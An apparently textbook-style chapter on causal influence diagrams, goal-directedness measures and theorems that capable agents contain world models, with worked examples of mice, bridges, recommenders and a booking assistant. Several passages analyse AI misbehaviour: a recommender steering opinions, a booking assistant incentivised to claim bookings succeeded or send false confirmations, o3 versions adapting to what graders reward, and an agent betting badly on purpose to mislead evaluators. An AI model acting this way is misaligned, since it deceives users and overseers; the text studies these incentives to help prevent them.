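A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. A and Q are therefore decisions, and Y and W are utilities. S and R are chance variables.

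Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. The actor chooses A to increase Y, and the critic chooses Q to increase W, so the system contains two agents.

### Mistakes that the method exposes

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether incentive analysis was reliable, using another diagram of this system that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. The critic's list, Q, affects W only through Y, so no path runs from Q to W through the state or the reward. The test for an instrumental control incentive therefore shows no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the whole system learns to influence both.

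Kenton and colleagues' algorithm returns two agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. One remedy is to use a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward, in which a single agent has the expected incentive on the state and the reward. The other would be to define incentives for agents that exert influence jointly, which Kenton and colleagues leave to future work. Until such a definition exists, a developer has to choose a level of detail at which the system looks like a single agent.

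The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a more uncomfortable case because it comes from the founding paper on incentives. If its predictor learned from ordinary logs, the mechanised graph has an arrow from the mechanism of the changed opinion to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another from the mechanism of the predicted clicks to the recommender's policy. The policy therefore depends on how posts change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of goal-directed influence. The ordinary diagram is the same whether the predictor learned from such logs or by a safer method.

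They conclude that designers can trust the graphical tests only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. This is a serious restriction because many systems contain a reward model, click predictor or filter trained on data about the thing the designers want to protect, and each of these components adds such an arrow.

### What the algorithm assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the right diagram under five assumptions:

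- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility with a directed path between them, and separate agents don't share a utility.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent knows about the change and acts optimally.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decision rules respond to changes for the sake of what happens downstream.
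- Experimenters can replace the function for any variable with any other function of its direct causes.

Some realistic systems break the first assumption. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot and a person share the person's utility, and the algorithm merges them into one agent. In another example, the first agent's action affects only the second agent's utility, and the first agent's utility depends only on what the second does. The first agent could still gain by following a rule that the second responds to, as people do when they promise favours in return. The algorithm labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

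The second and fifth assumptions make the procedure demanding. An experimenter could retrain a simulated mouse in a three-square world after every possible change, but nobody could retrain a large model after more than a few. The method will therefore mostly serve as a thought experiment for checking a diagram, and the actor-critic case shows that it is useful for this.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a utility is missing, the algorithm labels its direct causes as utilities, and if a decision is missing, it labels the decision's direct effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on how one describes the system.

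### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this definition gives a yes-or-no answer when a measure of degree would be more natural. They also note that relabelling an ordinary variable as a mechanism can change the answer, even though the causal model is essentially the same. Their alternative starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

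To use this idea, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. Assuming perfect behaviour would exclude clumsy agents. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, and for each level they find the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a range of imaginary agents with the same goal and different degrees of skill. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the success of the imaginary agent that best predicts the real one, compared with guessing at random:

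MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa^D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the real policy, π′ ranges over the imaginary agents with utility function U, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. With a single decision, the imaginary agents choose option d in situation s with probability

exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where β measures skill. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the best choice.

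In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way. Finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting imaginary agent does the same, which requires β = log 2. Under this agent, the mouse's actual moves have an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Under random guessing, they have log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

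The same calculation gives scores for other mice.

| What the mouse does | Best prediction: chance of going to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help to predict it. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because it would be unlikely to miss every time by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

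Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't affect the score, because β adjusts to compensate. The score is 0 if the system's decisions can't affect the utility, and at most the sum of log n_D over all decisions. Larger problems therefore allow higher scores. The score measures the evidence for a goal, and a longer series of choices can supply more evidence.

If we don't know the goal, we can choose some variables and search for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. The search can find means as well as ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables S d-separates the decisions from a target T, the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. An agent that aims at something next week will therefore also appear to aim at some state of the world tomorrow, provided all its influence on next week's outcome passes through tomorrow's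 state. Someone monitoring the system may then see evidence of a distant aim early.

### The cliff experiment

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach the far corner without stepping off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They scored policies against the environment's reward, then used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function.

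| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

With four goal squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at the goal. The search still found a high score because the optimal agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as though only those counted. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the actual reward gives because it isn't guaranteed to find the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

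The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is large for a policy that acts at random only a tenth of the time. Random steps near a cliff risk a large penalty, so a highly skilled imaginary agent would almost never take them, which is probably why the best fit is an agent with little skill. A competent but slightly erratic system could therefore look much less goal-directed than it is.

MacDermott and colleagues list several other limits. Computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, which may be infeasible for large systems. A deterministic system always gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards producing its own text would be pointless. MEG also uses only behaviour in the situations the system meets. Kenton and colleagues had objected to an earlier behavioural measure because it could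 count accidental success as agency, as with the rock in the pipe, and MEG has the same weakness. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that combining MEG with Kenton and colleagues' interventions might help separate real goals from ones that merely fit the data.

A low score can also mean that a system lacks the skill to reach its goal. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to separate ability from willingness in tests of language models. They first measure what a model can do in controlled settings, then work out the best it could achieve on the full task with those abilities, and compare this with its actual performance. Suppose a model reads a gauge correctly 90% of the time and picks the right valve after 80% of correct readings. If the task requires both, full use of these abilities would give a success rate of 72%, so a model that succeeds only half the time is not using them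 fully. The comparison depends on testing every ability the task requires, since a missing skill that nobody tested would look like a lack of effort.

### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

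In some of their examples, Rajcic and Søgaard change the mouse's situation. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering about is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement looks the same as a determined search for the black hole. They think that whether such a mouse counts as an agent depends on how we set up the model.

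The formula handles both cases better than this suggests. If every policy earns the same utility, the only imaginary agent is the random one, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when the cheese is missing, 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. To test whether a mouse likes cheese, an experimenter would need to put some in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that comparing performance with ability could, in theory, deal with such cases.

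Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. It might want to eat now or to store the cheese for later. A goal is generally difficult to distinguish from the same goal with one more condition.

Experiments can separate some of these. Putting cheddar on one side and bread on the other would test whether any food will do, and Kenton and colleagues recommend this kind of change to what the mouse's actions lead to. But an experimenter can test only the distinctions someone has thought of. Two goals that favour the same behaviour in every test will get the same score, and they may favour different behaviour later. This matters more for safety than the mouse example suggests, because the worrying case is a model whose goal matches the intended one in every test but differs from it in use.

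Rajcic and Søgaard's last main example has two mice in the same grid, each choosing where to go while taking the other into account. They say that a single-agent diagram can't represent this, and that methods for solving games become exponentially harder to apply as the number of possible decisions grows. They are right about the diagram if both mice are still adapting. Mechanised graphs can represent the loop between the mice's decision rules, but they don't remove the need to find the equilibria.

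We can still score one mouse's past behaviour without finding an equilibrium, though. We treat the other mouse's actual policy as part of the environment and measure how well the goal of getting cheese predicts what the first mouse did. That score might become misleading if the second mouse changed its policy, so the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions matters here too.

Measures that use a system's internals don't avoid the dispute. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a 2024 method by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal activity whether it was trained with sparse or dense rewards, and treated sparse rewards as the sign of goal-directedness. Someone has to decide that sparse rewards are the right examples of goal-directedness before the classifier can be trained. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges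 in simulations of many interacting agents.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "objective". MacDermott and colleagues hold that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour, so they would not object to being told that they measure the fit of a model. Once someone has fixed the environment, the decisions and the target variables, the score is a definite number that others can check. But different people can choose different variables and get different scores. An evaluator who suspects that a recommender is steering its users' politics, but measures only how long they stay, could get a low score for a system that is pursuing its aim very effectively.

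## What a robust agent must know about causes, and what its behaviour reveals

An incentive depends on what would raise an agent's utility, whether or not the agent knows what that is. The small recommender can learn by trial and error that polarising posts get 6.4 clicks and neutral ones 5, without learning why. To influence opinions deliberately, for example by finding new ways to polarise people when the old posts stop working, it would have to learn that posts change opinions and that opinions affect clicks.

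The recommender can't learn this from its logs, because they fit the rival account, in which opinions have no effect on clicks, equally well. The two accounts' predictions differ only if something else changes. Suppose a public campaign makes everyone immune to polarisation. If opinions affect clicks, the polarising post now gets 4 clicks and the recommender should switch to the neutral post, which still gets 5. In the rival account, the polarising post still gets 6.4. A recommender that reliably makes the right choice after such changes, without retraining, must have some information about which account is true.

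### A theorem about adapting to change

Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment that can change in many ways. A *local intervention* changes a variable using only that variable's own value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or swapping 0 and 1. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with known probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. An agent that had to detect the change would need at least as much knowledge.

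The agent's *regret* is the difference between the best attainable expected utility and its own. The theorem applies to tasks that meet two conditions:

- The task is *unmediated*, meaning that the decision doesn't affect any other variable that affects utility. Classifying images is usually an example.
- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment's variables. Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about them.

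In almost all environments, if the agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect utility, including ones it never observes. The exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence, such as a variable changing the spread of outcomes but never their average.

If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt prove conversely that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes. The same model would work for any utility function over those variables, so an agent trained for one purpose could have the knowledge it needs for many others.

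### Recovering a graph from a robot's choices

The proof gives a method for recovering the model. For example, a robot must decide whether to cross a bridge, but it can't see whether the river is in flood or the bridge is damaged. Waiting is worth 0. Crossing is worth 3, minus 1 if there is a flood and minus 10 if the bridge is damaged. We know these values, but not whether floods damage the bridge, a damaged bridge causes floods by blocking the river, or neither. We can tell the robot about a change and watch what it does.

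First, we tell it that engineers have stopped all flooding, and it crosses. This shows only that crossing is now worth more than 0. To find out how much more, we use a mixture. With probability q, the engineers just stop the flooding. Otherwise they stop the flooding and also damage the bridge, which makes crossing worth 3 − 10 = −7. Suppose the robot crosses if q is above 7/9 and waits if it is below. At 7/9, crossing and waiting must be equally good. If V is the value of crossing when the engineers only stop the flooding, then

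(7/9) × V + (2/9) × (−7) = 0,

so V = 2. But V also equals 3 − 10p, where p is the probability that the bridge is damaged, so p = 0.1.

The same steps work for other interventions. If the robot waits under an intervention, we mix that intervention with one that guarantees no flood and an intact bridge, under which crossing is worth 3.

| Intervention | Robot's choice | Value of q at which it switches | Value of crossing | What this implies |
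|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all flooding | Cross | 0.78 | 2 | 10% chance of damage |
| Flood the river | Wait | 0.43 | −4 | 60% chance of damage |
| Repair the bridge | Cross | 0.71 | 2.8 | 20% chance of flood |
| Damage the bridge | Wait | 0.29 | −7.2 | 20% chance of flood |

Flooding the river raises the chance of damage to the bridge, but damaging the bridge doesn't change the chance of a flood. The arrow therefore runs from flood to damage, and we found it without observing either variable.

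For larger graphs, Richens and Everitt start with the direct causes of utility and work backwards, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones. They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and measured how its errors depended on the agent's regret. The simulation shows that imperfect choices can reveal hidden structure, but it used policies with a known regret bound, so it doesn't establish whether trained systems would meet the theorem's conditions.

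### What the theorem leaves out

The restriction to unmediated tasks matters for incentive analysis because an instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through another variable to utility, and an unmediated task has no such path. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the recommender, or any agent that can tamper with its reward. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to these cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but their 2024 paper doesn't prove this.

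The theorem also requires the agent to cope with every mixture of local interventions on every variable. An agent that copes with fewer changes may know less, and Richens and Everitt leave open how much less.

The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the diseases and symptoms are causally related. A medical AI would need the same knowledge. The theorem therefore also limits what training can achieve. If the training data fit both "disease causes symptom" and "symptom causes disease", and nothing else favours either one, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every such change.

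Richens and Everitt suggest that models recovered from agents could support causal methods for preventing harm, deception and unfairness. This only partly answers critics who doubt that designers can obtain the causal models those methods need. The recovered model gives the effects of interventions, but not what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, which the definition of counterfactual harm requires.

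### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act over many steps, and varies the goal instead of the environment. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no reward. The agent can observe the state and reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities never change.

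A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen at some point, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if it achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

We extract the transition probabilities by asking the agent to bet on them. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's step onto an icy tile succeeds. We tell it to attempt the step ten times and to bet in advance on whether at most r attempts will succeed or more than r will. It signals its choice with its first action.

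If the step succeeds 70% of the time, the probability of more than 6 successes is 0.65 and the probability of more than 7 is 0.38. An optimal robot therefore bets on "more than r" up to r = 6 and on "at most r" from r = 7. We estimate the probability as 0.7 from the switch at 7 out of 10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse bet when the odds are close, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8.

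Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of questioning can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.22 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. At depth 10,001, the maximum error for the less reliable agent falls to 0.02. An agent that can achieve very deep goals even a tenth as often as an optimal agent must therefore have a policy that reflects accurate probabilities.

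The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, the estimate of P from an optimal agent at depth 101 could still be off by 0.0045, more than four times P, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions and have learned very little about rare accidents.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

The result doesn't apply to *myopic* agents, which only pursue goals they must achieve in the next step. To choose between two actions, such an agent has to know which is more likely to succeed, but not whether the chances are 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract any useful bounds on the transition probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's policy.

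This gives some support to the idea behind MONA, which trains an agent on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. But the theorem shows only that a myopic agent does not need a world model. The agent may still have one from earlier training. An agent that must predict an overseer's approval may also need to learn what the overseer knows about long-term consequences.

### The experiment, and a gap in causal knowledge

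Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more capable. The average error in the extracted model fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth at which average regret stayed within 0.04.

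The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. This is encouraging, but a transition table for 20 states is tiny. Even at that size, a full set of bets on ten attempts at each transition would take about 20,000 questions (20 × 5 × 20 transitions with ten thresholds each). Richens and colleagues leave methods for larger problems to future work.

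An agent needs less causal knowledge to achieve many goals in one environment than to adapt to changes in that environment. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't determine how two parts of the *same* state affect each other. Suppose the post is the recommender's action, and the user's opinion and clicks together are the next state. Both accounts of the recommender then have the same transition probabilities. An agent could achieve any goal about posts, opinions and clicks without knowing whether opinions cause clicks, so it might not know whether it has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

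### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that agents that randomise must also encode the transition probabilities if their failure rate is below one half. An agent could reach a failure rate of one half by tossing a coin for every bet, which would reveal nothing about those probabilities.

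Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. Each goal offers two sequences, such as one success or a set number of failures in a row. If a step succeeds 20% of the time, an optimal agent prefers seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (0.17). From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of success is between about 0.19 and 0.20. With such goals, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

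Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if the agent sees nothing. A blindfolded robot could place its bet on the icy tile and then wander at random until it had attempted the step ten times. It might win without knowing it, but to bet well it would have to know how often the step succeeds.

Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. If they referred only to what the robot observes, the blindfolded robot wouldn't need to know anything about the tile. If speed mattered, wandering might no longer be optimal and the theorem might fail.

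Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids goals about unseen states. This seems closer to the position of a real agent, which usually has to judge its success by what it can observe. When states are hidden, very different environments can lead to identical behaviour on all goals up to a given depth, so low regret doesn't generally let us recover the transition probabilities. Nayebi proves the weaker result that an agent that predicts its future observations well must have a memory that distinguishes between histories with different implications.

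For fully observed environments, Nayebi replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on *average* regret. Suppose the two sides of a bet have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Choosing the wrong side loses two thirds of the best possible success rate, so an agent whose regret on that bet is 0.1 can choose wrongly at most 15% of the time. Averaging this limit over many bets helps to explain how the 2025 experiment could succeed with agents that failed at some goals. However, part of the possible error depends on average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper.

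Nayebi also proves that even perfect transition probabilities generally aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions about what two different actions would have led to on the same occasion.

Agents with only one goal need to know much less. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy for a single non-constant reward carries n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the full transition table has 1,900 independent probabilities.

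### What it means to contain a model

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone could work out the model from the agent's policy. A printed list of the robot's bets on the icy tile would contain the figure 0.7 in this sense, although nothing in the list calculates or uses it. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem neither shows that an agent plans with its model nor supports deeper claims about what the agent knows.

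Evidence about mechanisms has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues examined a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training data, which is good evidence that the network used the representation.

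Richens and colleagues point out that researchers in such studies usually train a second model to read the network's activity, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the second model. Extracting a model from the policy avoids this problem and doesn't require access to the network's weights. But it may miss knowledge that an agent fails to act on, for example because the agent plans badly.

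The theorems also bear on an old dispute about whether intelligent agents need models. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This follows for agents that meet the theorems' conditions, though training without an explicit model may still be a good way to produce an implicit one. They also accept that an agent can't be expected to achieve long-term goals reliably in a domain whose workings are too complex to learn. Real-world agents may therefore fall well short of the conditions, and how much such agents must know is an open question.

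### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Even if an agent has a causal model, an observer may not be able to tell which one. Bellot and colleagues ask how well an observer can predict such an agent's decisions in an environment where nobody has seen it act. They again assume that the agent's model is right about the effects of its decisions where it has been observed, and call an agent with such a model *grounded*.

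In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to maximise recovery. Suppose 40% of patients have normal blood pressure, and all of them recover with treatment A but only half with treatment B. Among the other patients, a third recover whichever treatment they get. Now everyone starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal.

The AI may not choose A, even though A has cured everyone with normal blood pressure so far. The patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed may respond differently, perhaps because their habits affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. We know what happens to only 40% of patients, so recovery could be anywhere from 40% to 100% with A, and from 20% to 80% with B. The advantage of A is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, and its value in the AI's model could be anywhere in that range.

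An agent is *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. This AI is neither. If 90% of patients had started with normal blood pressure and the recovery rates were the same, recovery would be 90–100% with A and 45–55% with B, so we could be sure that the AI would choose A. Prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common in the data.

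The table shows how the range for A's advantage depends on what the observer can assume.

| Situation | Lowest possible advantage of A | Highest possible advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| The drug makes everyone's blood pressure normal | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| The same, but the AI pursues its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the recorded one | −0.64 | 0.82 |
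| In a new population, 90% of patients have normal blood pressure | −0.55 | 1 |
| Something unknown has changed how blood pressure arises | −1 | 1 |

The first row gives the exact limits. In the fourth row, the true range may be narrower than the one shown. In the last row, the observer can learn nothing from past behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues prove that this is always so when the nature of a change is completely unknown.

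Data from more environments narrow the range, and knowledge of the causal graph can narrow it too. For example, if the observer knows that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery after adjusting for some measured variable, they can learn more about the other patients from those who already had normal blood pressure.

Beliefs about fairness are harder to infer from an AI's behaviour. If utility is between 0 and 1, the AI could believe that a person's group changes their expected utility by any amount in a range of width 1, and that range always includes zero. Success rates do put some limits on how much harm a grounded AI can believe it is doing.

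Richens and Everitt's theorem avoids these limits by assuming that we can observe the agent's policy under every local intervention. An auditor has usually observed it in only one or a few environments. To see the rest, the auditor would have to observe the agent in the same conditions in which they want to predict its behaviour.

### When the observer is wrong about the goal

The methods for extracting a model also assume that we know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the robot at the bridge acts as though the penalty for damage is 20 instead of 10. When the engineers stop the flooding, it values crossing at 3 − 20 × 0.1 = 1, and it values crossing a bridge that is certain to be damaged at −17. It therefore switches at q = 17/18. If we still assumed a penalty of 10, we would mistake the robot's greater aversion to damage for a belief that damage is more likely, and calculate that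 it puts the chance at 26% instead of 10%.

The extraction method for agents with many goals has the same weakness, because it assumes that the agent is trying to win the bets we give it. An agent with some other aim could bet badly on purpose, and we would extract a false model.

Bellot and colleagues offer a partial remedy for their own setting. The third row of the table assumes that whenever the recorded measure indicates health, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time in the environment where the observer sees the AI act. The observer doesn't need to know how the two measures relate in the new conditions, because the range allows for every possibility. But someone has to justify the 90%, and without any such assumption the observer can't rule out either treatment.

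## Applying the analysis to trained systems

Suppose a company trains a booking assistant on its users' ratings. A user asks for a flight, the assistant calls a booking tool, and only the assistant sees whether the tool returns a confirmation or an error. The assistant replies, the user gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training makes well-rated replies more likely. To find out what the assistant has an incentive to do, we first have to draw this process as a causal influence diagram.

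### From a description to a diagram

We begin with the variables that the description mentions, then add others that we care about or that could link them:

- M, the user's message
- T, the tool's result
- D, the assistant's reply, which is the decision
- R, the rating, which is the utility
- H, whether the user ends up with a booking
- B, what the user believes about the booking
- G, how readily the user trusts the assistant

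The design fixes some of the arrows. The assistant reads the message and the tool's result, so M → D and T → D are information links. The message determines what the tool tries to book (M → T), and the tool's result affects whether there is a booking (T → H). The user can't see the result, so there is no arrow from T to B.

The remaining arrows are mostly guesses about people. The reply affects what the user believes (D → B) and perhaps whether they get a booking (D → H), for example by suggesting another flight. Users rate the reply according to their request and what they believe (M → R and B → R). Trusting users are easier to convince (G → B) and may write differently (G → M).

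We are least sure about H → B, which belongs in the diagram only if users can check their booking before they rate the reply. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the rule that there should be a directed path from X to Y exactly when changing X from outside could change Y. The company could check for this arrow by cancelling some test users' bookings after the reply and seeing whether their beliefs change before they rate it.

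The table shows what each version of the diagram admits. The last column merges H and B into one node, "the user's situation".

| Incentive | Users can't check | Users can check | H and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response incentive on the tool's result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Response incentive on the user's trust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental control incentive on belief | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the merged node |
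| Instrumental control incentive on the booking | No | Yes | Yes, as part of the merged node |

If users can't check whether the booking worked, the message and the reply d-separate the tool's result from the rating, and the minimal reduction drops T → D. Some optimal policy therefore gives the same reply, such as "Your flight is booked," whether or not the booking worked. Asking for the rating after users have looked for their ticket would give the assistant a reason to use the tool's result, but the assistant would still have an incentive to influence what users believe.

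Merging H and B hides this problem. In the merged diagram, the tool's result affects the user's situation, which affects the rating, so the diagram admits a response incentive on the result even if users can't check. Its arrows are all correct, but it no longer shows that the rating depends only on the belief. A positive answer means only that an incentive is possible, so merging the nodes loses the one useful finding, that there is no such incentive when users can't check.

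Splitting nodes can also mislead, as when a diagram of an actor-critic system treats only the critic as an agent. Some nodes, such as G, have to stay, because without G the diagram would not show that a message contains clues about who will believe a false reply.

### Software for the tests

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that runs these tests. The user lists the arrows and names the decision and the utility, and the library treats every other node as a chance node. In the grade-prediction example, one line of code removes the predictor's access to the high-school variable, and another repeats the test for response incentives.

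If the user also supplies probabilities or functions, PyCID can find an optimal policy, calculate the value of an observation and predict the effects of interventions. For models with several agents, it can compute Nash equilibria. According to the repository record *pycid* on ecosyste.ms, the latest change to the code as of August 2025 was in September 2023.

### Comparing proposals for safe AI

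The 2019 paper uses the diagrams to compare the leading proposals for training advanced AI safely. In two of them, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent learns what a person wants. Reward modelling uses the person's feedback to train a model that supplies the rewards. In CIRL, the reward depends directly on the person's preferences, and the agent never sees the reward.

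The last column of the table follows from tracing the paths in each diagram.

| Scheme | What determines the score | Can the system influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | A model trained on feedback about past behaviour | Yes, through the feedback |
| CIRL | The person's true preferences and the state of the world | Only through the world, not the preferences |
| Supervised learning | A label produced independently of the answer | No |
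| Prediction scored after people act on it | What then happens | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle | What would happen if nobody read the answer | No |
| Debate | A user's judgement of which of two systems argued better | Yes, by persuasion |

Suppose a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors may sell and bankrupt the company, making the prediction accurate. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from causing this, because its score comes from a world in which investors never saw the prediction.

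The booking assistant has the same weakness as reward modelling, since its score comes from people it can influence. The comparison doesn't show which scheme is best. In debate, for instance, the debaters are meant to influence the judge, and the scheme's success depends on whether true arguments are more persuasive than false ones.

### Unknown and changing graphs

The method requires a known, fixed graph, and its tests don't measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues expect design choices to determine many of the arrows, but in the booking example about half of them depend on how people behave.

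The graph is harder to complete for an agent with many tools. If the company gave its assistant an email account, the assistant could send users false confirmations, and the designers might not think of this when they drew the diagram. It is safer to assume that such an agent's actions can affect almost any variable. The only way to rule out an incentive to influence a variable is then to cut the path from that variable to the reward, as the counterfactual oracle does. Developers also have the most direct control over this part of the diagram.

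### Do trained networks pursue reward?

Most of the incentive concepts describe optimal policies, which training seldom produces. More fundamentally, a trained network may not aim at reward at all. Alex Turner (2022) argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target* for model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The AI may later work out that the button causes these updates. But it has no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to press it. If the AI has come to care about putting trash away, it may avoid the button, since being rewarded for pressing it would make the AI care less about trash.

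Turner considers two replies:

- **Some algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximises reward.** The proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly. An AI that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore like that and may never try tampering.
- **Training selects for high reward.** It selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, a network that looks for red objects does just as well. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but few people make that their aim.

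He accepts that agents may value reward to some extent, and that training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, since the tasks have reward in common. He had not analysed networks that start as pretrained language models, which can learn about graders and ratings before reinforcement learning begins. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which versions of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they believed the grader rewarded, suggest that his conclusion doesn't hold for every such model.

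The 2019 comparison of safety proposals anticipates part of this objection. It calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because a network whose weights no longer change receives no reward after training. It claims that the network still *acts as if* it were maximising the training reward, and Turner disputes this claim. A LessWrong post, *two notions of a goal*, distinguishes the process that shapes an agent from the agent's own pursuit of goals. These are separate once training ends, but they happen together in an agent that keeps learning. An assistant retrained every week on new ratings falls between these two cases.

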